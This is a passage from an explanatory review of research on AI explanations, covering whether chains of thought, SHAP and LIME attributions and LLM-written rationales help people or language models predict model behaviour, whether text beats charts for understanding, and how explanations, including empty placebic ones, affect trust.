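When asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the model answered "Arthur Woolf". The word template gave only "Arthur" as the most important word, which doesn't help a reader predict the model's other answers. The sentence template quoted a whole sentence from the passage, including its mention of a method Woolf invented in 1804. The fluent rewrite was more pleasant to read, but it kept only the patent and left out the earlier invention, so it was less useful for predicting the model's answer to a question about 1804.

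GPT-5-mini never saw the passage, so a quoted sentence could help simply by containing the next answer. Hong and Roth tested this for Llama 3 by quoting a random sentence. The gain was 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence the attribution picked, so the choice of sentence matters. But the attributed sentence may help without revealing how Llama 3 works. The unanswerable questions in this collection imitate answerable ones, so many pairs may concern the same sentence, and the sentence behind the first answer would then also help with the second question.

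Adding the top word to the top sentence cut Llama 3's gain from 16.9 to 8.9 points. The longer template contains everything in the shorter one, so GPT-5-mini must have responded to the wording. When Hong and Roth used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the reader instead, the gain from the top sentence shrank to 3.9 points, while the chain of thought still added 17.9. The advantage of chains of thought looks reliable, but the size of the gain from template sentences depends on which language model reads them.

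The poor results for reasons given after the answer may be specific to this task. In Hong and Roth's earlier experiment, such reasons helped the language-model readers slightly more than chains of thought did. Those readers needed information about the criterion GPT-4 was applying, whereas this task mostly required information about the contents of the passage, and chains of thought included more of it.

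For instance, one follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. According to the chain of thought, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Given this explanation, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Across all the pairs for Llama 3, adding chains of thought made 332 wrong predictions correct and 43 correct ones wrong.

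### How much of the gain is about the task

In the Eastern Medicine case, GPT-5-mini had information about the passage that would have helped it predict any competent model's answers. Hong and Roth tested how common this was by giving GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and having it predict a different model's answers.

| Model to predict | Gain from its own chain of thought | Gain from another model's chain of thought |
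|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen2.5) |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama 3), 17.4 (Qwen2.5) |
| Qwen2.5 | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama 3), 21.8 (Mistral) |

The average gain was 21.5 points with the model's own reasoning and 19.6 with another model's. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore did not depend on which model wrote the reasoning. The gain was highest with the model's own reasoning in every row, so that reasoning probably carried a little information about the particular model.

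The shared part may still be true of the models, since all three were given the same passages and may have reached their answers in much the same way. But if one bank's rationale helped the officer almost as much in predicting another bank's model, she would have learned mostly about lending in general. That might improve her decisions, but an applicant who wants to know why this bank refused a loan that another would have approved needs the part of the rationale that is specific to this bank's model.

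Hong and Roth also trained a smaller language model to imitate each of the three models, with or without the explanations in its training data. At test time, the imitator was given the passage and the new question but no explanation. Training on chains of thought improved its match with Llama 3 by 15.3 points and with Mistral by 3.3. Training on template sentences changed the match by one point or less. This fits the suspicion that the quoted sentences had mainly supplied GPT-5-mini with facts from a passage it hadn't been given.

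*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favourable results for self-generated rationales. Every tested model's explanations helped other language models predict its behaviour, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the other models' wrong predictions. The conclusion was the same for chains of thought and for explanations written for users. The weakest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest level of ability, larger models did not reliably do better.

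Language-model readers can also ignore an explanation and do the task themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examines this with four fairly small language models, which predicted how other models had classified texts such as film reviews and news articles. The classifier had been wrong in half of the test cases, so a reader who always gave the true label would match it 50% of the time. Readers who saw only the task and the names of the classes matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Even a reader who matched every correct classification would have to repeat 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 70%, so the readers evidently tended to err on the same texts as the classifiers.

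Readers could often guess the model's output without an explanation, so attributions and rationales changed few of their predictions. The gains were clearest where guessing was hard, as with emotions like anger and annoyance.

Replacing the class names with codes such as "Class_1", so that the reader needs the explanation, created a new shortcut. The best-scoring "explanation" in that setting only named the real class behind each code, and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including such empty explanations as a control, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and choosing many cases that the model gets wrong.

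For a credit model, the most revealing test cases would be those where the model departs from common sense. For example, the model trained on old German loans counted it in an applicant's favour to have no checking account. A reader who could predict that from a rationale would have learned something about the model.

### Five tests with electricity forecasts

Lukassen and colleagues tried to measure several kinds of usefulness at once, in five experiments with 2,730 judgments. A conventional model forecast a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks, from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values into texts of the kind that had earned high ratings for quality. The same two language models then acted as judges in place of people, with instructions to answer like someone who knows little about machine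 learning.

Judges always saw the forecast and the features, and they usually saw the SHAP values and the model's past accuracy. The table compares their performance with and without the rationale.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. The same, with a text about a different week as a control | 45.0% | 47.9% (right week), 45.8% (wrong week) |
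| 3. Predict whether changing three features would raise the forecast, lower it or hardly affect it | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Estimate the error for a new week after studying five examples, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5. Recognise forecasts made from implausible data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four experiments showed a detectable gain in accuracy. Only the third is a simulation test in the sense used here, because the others concern the forecast's error or reliability rather than the model's output.

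The intervals are wide, however. In the third experiment, the text multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.37, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 2.37, so the data fit anything from a slight loss to more than a doubling of the odds. In the fourth, the interval ran from 0.75 to 4.61. Lukassen and colleagues also calculated the probability that each effect was too small to matter. They required a probability of 95% to conclude that the text made no practical difference, but every comparison fell below 50%.

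The tasks about error size were also very hard. For 29 of the 60 weeks, the forecast was off by 5% to 15%. A judge who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time in the first two experiments, better than the judges did in any condition. However, their instructions discouraged them from defaulting to a safe middle answer. If the size of a forecast's error can hardly be estimated from the available information, no explanation of the forecast can help much.

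More importantly, the judges in the third experiment already had the SHAP values that the text described. A language model can read a table of scores, so it has little to gain from the same numbers in prose. The text is meant for the many end users who can't read such a table. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test the text without the table, because the text would have repeated the missing scores. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a text could replace a table that the reader doesn't understand.

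The second experiment is a language-model version of the experiments psychologists have run on people with placebic explanations. The judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with a text about a different week. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of a text raises confidence, whatever its content. The averages support this, but the increases are small, and the one for the wrong text was of borderline statistical significance. In the first experiment, adding the text to the scores and accuracy figures did not reliably change confidence.

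The clearest result comes from the fifth experiment, where the text made judges more likely to accept a forecast as reliable, even when it was bad. Lukassen and colleagues copied each week but made recent electricity use abnormally low for winter or abnormally high for summer. They ran the forecasting model on these copies, computed new SHAP values and had new texts written. The judges then had to say whether each forecast was reliable. With the text, they recognised 98.3% of the ordinary forecasts as reliable, up from 95.0% without it, but caught only 15% of the bad ones, down from 30%.

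This is the only one of the five experiments whose interval excludes an effect of zero, but most of the drop came from one judge. DeepSeek-R1 caught 55% of the bad forecasts without the text and 29% with it. GPT-4o's rate had little room to fall, going from 5% to 1%.

The texts described the new SHAP values as if nothing were wrong with the data. Each value correctly described how the model had treated its input, so checking the texts against the values would have found no errors. The instructions for writing the texts also included the model's usual error and a request to say how much confidence the forecast deserved, which may have made the texts more reassuring. But the usual error doesn't show how accurate a forecast is when the input is unlike the model's training data. In a bank, an application with monthly income entered as annual income could likewise get a smooth and accurate explanation.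 Lukassen and colleagues suggest computing a separate warning about unusual inputs and showing it before the text.

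## Whether people understand text better than charts

The usual argument for putting feature attributions into words is that charts of scores confuse people, whereas anyone can follow a sentence. Researchers test this by measuring *felt understanding*, which is how well people say they understood an explanation, and *tested understanding*, which is how well they answer questions that have right answers. Text usually beats charts on felt understanding. The results on tested understanding are mixed, and most of the experiments changed the explanation's content as well as its format.

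### How people misread the charts

Even professionals misread attribution charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a trained model, its data and one of two explanation tools. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One tool was the SHAP software, and the other displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature, so its charts show the effects the model itself uses.

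The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants voiced suspicion. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

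Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and asked them what the charts' axes represented. For the chart that explained a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and another 16.4% gave a correct but incomplete description. Nearly a quarter only repeated the axis label. More than half misunderstood the axis, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes. In the loan case, an officer who mistook the scores for predictions would read 0.25 beside "missed payments" as a 25% chance that the applicant would default.

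People who used SHAP read their charts less accurately than people who used the GAM, were less confident and found the work harder. The two groups also saw different models, so SHAP may not explain all of these differences. One of the observed data scientists admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were, but said, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason."

Some people in the survey saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features looked most important. These people had less confidence in the model than everyone else, but they were about as confident that the explanation was reasonable and about as willing to put the model into use.

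How hard a chart is to read may depend on the case. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues tested 46 people with technical backgrounds on a model that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. Participants studied SHAP or LIME charts for three low-priced homes, then answered questions about how the features affected two new ones. The model was confident about one new home, while the other was near the decision boundary, where the model would switch to a different class. SHAP users averaged 8.18 for the clear case and 5.55 for the borderline one, but LIME users' scores did not change reliably.

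There was only one home of each kind, so something else about the borderline home could have made it harder. But the participants' complaints suggest one possible cause. SHAP's software stretches the bars to fill the chart, so features that barely matter can still get long bars, and several SHAP users said the changing scale had misled them. If the problem is general, it affects borderline applicants, who have more reason than most to ask for an explanation.

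Jalali and colleagues also asked 20 participants which of the two homes was more difficult. Fifteen chose the clear case, which they had seen first. None of those 15 had answered the questions about the borderline home correctly.

Experts can like a chart without knowing what it measures. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German clinicians, most of them cardiologists, about a prototype that used seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure was about to worsen suddenly. The clinicians saw three explanations for one patient: a SHAP bar chart, a table showing what risk the model would predict if blood values were different, and a short written rule that cited two of the values. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten ranked the rule last.

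Several clinicians found the chart's labels and units unclear until the interviewer explained them. "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is," one cardiologist said. Participants also recommended marking the normal range for each blood value, and one wanted to see how the values had changed over time.

Clinicians compare a blood value with what is usual in healthy people. A normal range would supply that comparison, but SHAP values are measured from the model's average prediction. In the prototype's data, 95 of the 173 sets of results came from patients whose condition had worsened. If the software used this data as its background, the average prediction was probably around 50%. A plainly abnormal blood value could then get a small score, or even a reassuring one, because most of the other patients were just as ill.

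The rankings are weak evidence for one cardiologist's view that in everyday practice "visualization beats text". The chart covered all seven blood values, while the written rule covered only two and gave the risk as between 67% and 100%. Ten of the 15 clinicians complained that the rule was too simple. Haas and colleagues also didn't test whether anyone had read the chart correctly. Ten clinicians said the chart matched their own experience, which is a good reason to like it but doesn't show that they understood the scores.

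### Sentences and tables of scores

The earliest direct comparison kept the content of the two formats nearly the same. *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning* (Forrest, Sripada and colleagues, 2018) explained one credit refusal by a neural network trained on German credit data. Sixteen people saw a table of LIME scores with up to 19 decimal places, and 23 saw a text generated by a template from the same scores. Both versions mentioned all nine features.

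| | Table of scores | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, out of 5 | 3.63 | 4.35 |
| Named the most influential feature | 81% | 91% |
| Right about features that favoured the applicant | 90% | 64% |
| Right about features that counted against the applicant | 93% | 83% |
| Agreed that the decision was close (1 is the right answer) | 2.00 | 1.30 |

The differences in the first, third and last rows were statistically significant. People with the text felt they understood more, and they were better at judging whether the decision had been close. People with the table were better at picking out what had counted in the applicant's favour.

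The details of the text probably explain both test results. The text gave the features' total influence as 81% towards refusal and 19% towards approval. Readers of the table would have had to add up nine long decimals to work this out. The text's advantage on that question therefore probably came from the template having already done the sum, and a total at the bottom of the table might have helped as much. But the favourable features came at the very end of the text, in a list of "minor influences". One of them was a history of delayed payments, which few people would expect to help an applicant. In the table, the favourable features were the ones without a minus sign.

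Forrest and colleagues thought that their text overloaded readers by mentioning every feature, and they wanted later versions to keep only the important ones. That might well improve the text, but the text and chart would no longer give readers the same information. Their experiment was also small, covering a single decision and 39 participants, 35 of whom had at least a bachelor's degree.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared many more kinds of explanation. Their 286 participants answered 14 common-sense questions about imaginary people, such as what someone would probably do next, with advice from a virtual robot that was wrong five times. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none, then filled in a 30-item questionnaire about how well the explanations had worked for them. Scores could range from 30 to 210.

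| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| What would have to change for the second-likeliest answer | 177 |
| Three similar examples | 172 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
| Table of scores for every feature | 167 |
| Sentence giving the share of experts who chose an answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | 164 |
| None | 158 |
| Table of probabilities for each answer | 145 |

The closest comparison of text with feature attribution is between the sentence that named the top feature, at 170, and the table of feature scores, at 167. With groups of this size, that gap is far too small to draw a conclusion from. The sentence about experts reliably beat the table of probabilities, but it also credited the figures to human experts, which many people would find more meaningful than a probability from a robot. Silva and colleagues point out that the sentences in both pairs contained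 less information than the tables. Readers may have preferred them because there was less to read.

The questionnaire measures how well participants felt they understood, using statements such as "I understood the agent's reasoning". But the robot had no reasoning to understand, because the researchers had written every explanation by hand. The kind of explanation had no detectable effect on how many questions participants answered correctly.

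### Stories written by GPT-4

The strongest results in favour of text come from Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a table of SHAP values and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model might have made its prediction. The story had to use only the largest SHAP values and end with a summary.

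In one survey, 66 members of the public each read two stories and found them convincing as interpretations of the prediction 93.2% of the time. These readers saw a description of the features but not the SHAP values, so they couldn't have noticed if a story misreported one, and their answers measure plausibility. Thirty-six data scientists, who did see the SHAP values, found the stories convincing 77.8% of the time. Five of them objected that the stories made assumptions that might be wrong, and six saw little added value because the chart already contained the same information.

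The five had a point, because the story in the paper's loan example places the applicant in "their own house" when the application lists the housing as rented. The story also describes savings of less than 100 Deutschmarks as "significant". Newer language models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

Martens and colleagues also measured how much the attribution added to a story's appeal, using pictures that a model had mislabelled. In one, the model labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. People wrote their own explanation of each mistake and then compared it with GPT-4's. When GPT-4 was told which part of the picture had changed the label, 75.4% found its story at least as convincing as their own. When it wasn't told, 66.8% did. GPT-4 could apparently write a fairly convincing story about an error without being told the cause.

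To test understanding, a separate survey asked 68 people four kinds of question about a credit model. Each person answered them once with a SHAP story and once with a SHAP chart, for different applicants. The table shows how many answered correctly.

| Question | Story | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
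| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant credit? (correct if same as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The 50-point gap on the first question is the largest advantage for text in any of these experiments, but the question suited the stories unusually well because it asked for a summary, and every story ended with one. People with the chart had to put together their own summary from about 20 features, most of which the story had left out. The result shows that a short text can spare readers the work of picking out what matters, though a chart of the three or four largest scores with a one-line caption might have spared them most of that work too.

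The second question is more interesting because it is about the model's behaviour, making it a simple version of the simulation test. The 16-point gain is statistically significant on a one-sided test and somewhat surprising, since neither a SHAP chart nor an accurate description of one shows what would happen if a feature changed. The stories may have helped by clarifying which features counted for and against the applicant, which is often enough to guess the direction of a change.

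Most people (72.1%) said the stories helped them understand the prediction faster than the charts did, but they actually took about 11% longer to answer with the stories. Perhaps reading a paragraph feels quicker than working out a chart because the reader always knows what to do next.

### The QCancer experiment

In all these comparisons, the text and the chart differed in content, at least slightly. Rago, Palfi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of content and format in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024). They used QCancer, a statistical tool that estimates a patient's cancer risk from symptoms and other facts. In an earlier study, family doctors had taken no more notice of QCancer when its prediction came with a chart of feature weights, and the researchers suspected that the doctors found the chart hard to understand.

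The new experiment used invented patients who might have stomach or gullet cancer. One of them, Joyce Acorn, is 65 and smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She has indigestion, difficulty swallowing and a poor appetite, and QCancer estimates her risk at 31.9%. Rago and colleagues explained such predictions with SHAP and a simpler attribution method, Occlusion-1. Both methods compared the patient with a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the same sex.

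Occlusion-1 changes one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records how far the prediction falls:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

Here x is the patient and f(x) is the predicted risk. If Joyce could swallow normally, her predicted risk would be about 1.1%, so difficulty swallowing gets a score of 30.8 percentage points. In the loan case, with a clean record and a long-held job as the baseline, the same method would give 0.375 to the missed payments and 0.30 to the short job. Each score is how much the prediction would drop if only that fact were different.

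Occlusion-1 is easier to put into words than SHAP because each score is the change in the prediction when one feature is removed. But the scores are not shares of the prediction, and anyone who read them that way would be badly confused. Joyce's six largest scores add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times her total risk, because her symptoms and risk factors greatly increase each other's effect.

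The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, saw the SHAP scores as a bar chart and the Occlusion-1 scores as either a bar chart or text. The text was a list of lines such as "age of 65 increased this risk by 28.743% (relative to age of 40)". Every version showed six features and included a note on how to read the numbers. Each participant judged four patients, two with the SHAP chart and two with one of the Occlusion-1 versions, and rated from 0 to 10 how well they thought they understood each explanation.

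| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| SHAP text | not tested | not tested |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Among the public, people's sense of understanding seems to have depended on the format of the explanation rather than the method used to produce it. Switching from the SHAP chart to the Occlusion-1 chart made no difference. Putting the Occlusion-1 scores into words raised felt understanding by about a point, although the estimate is rough (95% interval 0.19 to 1.94).

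The students' ratings don't fit this pattern. They rated the Occlusion-1 chart and text almost equally, and both somewhat higher than the SHAP chart. Only the text's lead over the SHAP chart was statistically significant, and Rago and colleagues suggest that a preference for text may fully explain the students' preference for Occlusion-1. But the estimated leads were nearly the same, at 0.67 points for the text and 0.51 for the chart. The results could equally mean that the students found the simpler method clearer in either format. Medical students probably see more charts than most people, so words may help them less.

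Trust ratings were less consistent. The public trusted the Occlusion-1 text more than the SHAP chart, and the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart. In both groups, trust did not differ reliably between the text and the chart of the same scores.

Results were much worse on the test of understanding. After each explanation, participants went to a new page and chose the correct description of a feature's percentage from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the Occlusion-1 scores, the correct description was almost the same as the note that had accompanied them. The table shows the approximate chance of a correct answer, converted from the odds that Rago and colleagues report.

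| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |

Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was clearly better than guessing, and it was not reliably better than their result for SHAP. Most participants could identify the most important feature, and 86% of the students did so for at least three of their four patients. They could find the largest number or the longest bar but couldn't say what it measured. They still rated their understanding above the middle of the scale.

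For this test, Rago and colleagues combined the people who had seen the Occlusion-1 chart with those who had seen the text, because they considered the format irrelevant to the question. The published results therefore can't show whether the text helped anyone understand the scores, as opposed to feeling that they did, although the experiment must have collected the answers needed to check.

The other gap is the missing text version of SHAP. Rago and colleagues left it out because they saw no accurate and manageable way to put SHAP values into words. They argue that a simplified version would misrepresent SHAP and make the test unfair. A sentence such as "Missed payments raised the estimate by 25 percentage points" is easy to read, but it wrongly suggests that the estimate would be 25 points lower without them. An accurate sentence would have to say that 25 points is the average increase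 over all the orders in which the features could be added, and few applicants would learn much from that.

Still, nearly every system for narrating SHAP produces the simplified sentence, so that version most needs testing. The SHAP chart is no less misleading, because a bar has no verb and readers have to supply one themselves. They may well choose the same wrong one.

### When the same content appears in both formats

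Another experiment, with 280 people, tested three explanation techniques, each presented as text to one group and as a graphic to another. Half the participants estimated people's risk of obesity, and the other half estimated people's risk of reoffending. They then saw an AI model's prediction, either without an explanation or with a feature attribution, a rule or a counterfactual (a change that would alter the prediction). Participants ticked the features they thought had mattered most to the model, and the researchers compared these with the features in the explanation.

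In the obesity task, people found more of the right features from text than from a graphic when the explanation was an attribution or a rule, but the graphic worked better for counterfactuals. The reoffending task showed no clear effect of format. The technique mattered more than the format. With rules about obesity, half the participants were right about at least 90% of the features they ticked, while counterfactuals did no better than no explanation. Counterfactuals did poorly partly because they are meant to describe a change, not to list the features that mattered.

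Each group had only 20 people, so a result that appears in one task and not the other deserves caution. Ticking the listed features also tests careful reading more than understanding. But if the result holds up, it would mean that whether text is clearer than a chart depends on what the explanation contains.

Format had no detectable effect on how much people felt they understood in either task, and those who felt they understood more did no better at identifying the right features. Kaur and colleagues found a closer link in their survey, where confidence in reading the charts correlated at 0.49 with accuracy in reading them. Their participants had worked with machine learning and may have been better at noticing when they didn't understand. Szymanski and colleagues, whose work Rago and colleagues review, found that laypeople preferred visual explanations to written ones but misread them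 more often. A bank that asked its customers which format they liked could easily choose the one they understood less well.

### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether words help, an experimenter has to change the words and nothing else. For the loan applicant with missed payments and a new job, that would take at least four versions:

| | SHAP values | Predictions for altered applications |
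|---|---|---|
| Chart | Bars of 25 and 10 percentage points | Bars at 55%, 25% and 17.5% |
| Text | "The missed payments raised the estimate by 25 percentage points, and the short time in the job raised it by 10." | "The estimate is 55%. With longer in the job, it would be 25%. Without the missed payments, it would be 17.5%." |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of the words, and comparing the columns that of the content. If text helps in one column but not the other, its effect depends on the content, as it seemed to in the obesity task. The QCancer experiment had three of the four cells, so it could compare text with a chart for only one of its methods.

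Everything else should match across each column, including the features, their order, the rounding and the baseline. If the text ends with a summary, the chart needs the same summary as a caption. A further version could add a reason to the text, such as that new employees are more likely to be laid off, but it would need to be compared with an otherwise identical text to show whether readers benefited from the prose or from the reason. A version with both chart and text would be useful too, since most real systems could easily show both.

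The readers' own knowledge is harder to control. Jalali and colleagues replaced the feature names with codes such as F1 after finding in a trial run that participants were answering from what they already believed about things like crime rates. This is a purer test of the chart, but it would spoil most rationales, since nobody can give a sensible reason why F1 should matter. It is probably better to keep the names and include some predictions that go against common sense, such as the delayed payments that counted in a borrower's favour, because a reader who gets those right must have used the explanation.

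The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of versions. Most of these experiments tested people on what the explanation contained, such as which feature came first, which ones counted in the applicant's favour, and what the percentage meant. People need to answer such questions, but an officer could remember the SHAP sentence perfectly and still mispredict the model's estimate for an applicant who had been in the job longer. People who read a text could therefore do better than people who saw a chart on every question about the scores, yet be more firmly mistaken about the model. To detect this, experimenters have to ask what the model would predict for new applicants and check the answers against its actual predictions.

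## Whether rationales raise trust, and what in them does so

A rationale that gives a loan officer the wrong idea of how a model works can still make her more willing to follow the model's advice. Researchers measure this willingness by asking people how much they trust the system or by recording what they do with its advice. The two measures sometimes give different results.

### Measuring trust by what people do

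When the advice is a number, a common measure of behaviour is *weight of advice*. A person makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and makes a final estimate. The score is the share of the distance to the advice that the person has moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 35%, sees the model's prediction of 55%, and settles on 45%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points between her estimate and the model's, so her weight of advice is 0.5. If she settles on 50% instead because of a rationale, her weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

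The formula is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the advice is 55%, an officer who goes from 54% to 57% gets a score of 3, though she has hardly changed her mind. If she starts at 55%, the formula divides by zero.

The measure also doesn't account for whether the advice is accurate. If the applicant's true risk was 30%, the rationale that moved the officer to 50% made her estimate worse, but her score is still 0.75. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites earlier researchers who made the same objection.

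### Clinicians and blood transfusions

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports one of the most favourable results for written explanations. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about six case descriptions, before and after seeing advice from an AI system. The advice was the result alone, the result with SHAP, or the result with SHAP and an explanation in clinical terms. The table gives average scores for three groups of departments and, in the last row, for all the clinicians.

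| | Result alone | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, medical | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Weight of advice, surgical | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Weight of advice, emergency | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Trust, medical | 26.4 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Trust, surgical | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Trust, emergency | 24.5 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
| Satisfaction, medical | 20.5 | 27.2 | 32.0 |
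| Satisfaction, surgical | 18.0 | 25.7 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction, emergency | 15.8 | 29.4 | 32.1 |
| Usability out of 100, everyone | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every score rose at each step. Senior doctors changed the most. They gave a weight of 0.34 to the result alone and 0.73 to the fullest version. The clinicians did not find the extra material complicated, and they were more inclined to use the system often.

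The surgical departments show why stated trust and behaviour need separate measures. Their trust rose by almost 6 points, more than in the medical departments, but their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance. The group was small, so a real change in its behaviour might have gone undetected. Across all the clinicians, those who trusted the system more did tend to accept more of its advice. But someone with only the trust scores would have concluded that the explanations worked as well on surgeons as on everyone else.

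Most of the increase in satisfaction came with SHAP, before the clinicians saw any clinical explanation. The study design probably accounts for part of the increase with SHAP, because clinicians who saw the result alone were rating an explanation they hadn't received.

The study can't show that text works better than SHAP, because the researchers added the text to SHAP instead of replacing SHAP with it. Clinicians who saw the fullest version had more to read and more information. Testing the clinical explanation without SHAP would have shown whether the scores added anything to the text. The study also measured acceptance, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians made better decisions.

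### Whether an empty reason works as well

The clinicians may have responded to the content of the clinical explanation, or simply to being given one. To separate the two, researchers use a *placebic explanation*, a text that looks like an explanation but contains no information about the case. For the loan, it might be "The model estimates a risk of 55% because the details of this application indicate that level of risk."

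The name goes back to an experiment that Langer, Blank and Chanowitz published in 1978. Somebody asked to go ahead of other people at a photocopier, giving a real reason, no reason, or the empty reason of having to make copies. According to the summary in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people accepted less informative excuses when the inconvenience to them was small. Langer and colleagues proposed that people consider a reason's content carefully only when something prompts them to.

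On this theory, a clinician deciding on a transfusion should notice an empty reason because the decision is serious. A loan decision should be serious enough too, but an officer on her eightieth application of the day may accept an empty reason without noticing, as people did in the photocopier study.

Later experiments with AI systems have had mixed results. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that empty explanations for healthy food recommendations raised trust as much as real ones, though with few participants. Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier more often than no explanation did. But in an experiment by Liu, empty explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had supplied them.

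Shymanski and colleagues ran two experiments in which people practised a task with an AI assistant and then took a test without it. The first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), taught two chess tactics. When a player made a wrong move during practice, the assistant recommended the best one. One group saw only the move. Another also saw an empty explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw an informative one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers excluded unfinished and careless attempts, which left test results from 70 people. They scored each puzzle as 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds), so that quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest.

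In the second experiment, 189 people chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start drawing their Social Security pensions. After each practice case, everyone saw the best age. In one case, the empty explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The informative version explained that someone with a long life ahead should wait for larger monthly payments. The table gives average results for both experiments.

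| | No explanation | Empty | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score, practice (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess score, test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pension error in years, practice (lower is better) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Pension error in years, test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both tests, people who had received informative explanations did reliably better than people who had received empty ones. Their lead over people who had received no explanation was statistically significant only for the bonus payments in the pension test, which rewarded answers within a few years of the best age.

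The ratings showed no such difference. In the pension experiment, the two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the assistant, and Shymanski and colleagues could rule out a gap of more than half a point on the seven-point scale. In the chess experiment, none of the ratings differed reliably, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

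The choice of questions partly explains why people seemed unable to tell an empty explanation from an informative one. Two of the three statements about the assistant concerned enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent," and a person can enjoy an assistant that teaches them nothing. On statements about whether the explanations had helped, the informative ones scored somewhat higher in the pension experiment, though the difference could be due to chance. People who did well on the test also gave the explanations more credit, whichever kind they had seen.

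In both experiments, people given empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people given none, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to be. In the chess experiment, this may have been because part of the screen blurred whenever a message appeared, which slowed players down. Neither experiment measured trust.

In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, language models acting as judges were slightly more confident even when given a text about the wrong week. By contrast, content affected trust in the film experiment by Feng and colleagues, where a personalised text raised trust but a generic one did not, though neither described how the system had chosen the film. A rationale for a prediction about a loan could similarly raise trust by mentioning the applicant's employer and the loan's purpose, whether or not the model had used them.

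### Trust in wrong answers

Extra trust can do harm only when the model is wrong. To study that case, Palod and colleagues gave people eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for every right judgement. They had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about physics but could seldom solve the problems themselves.

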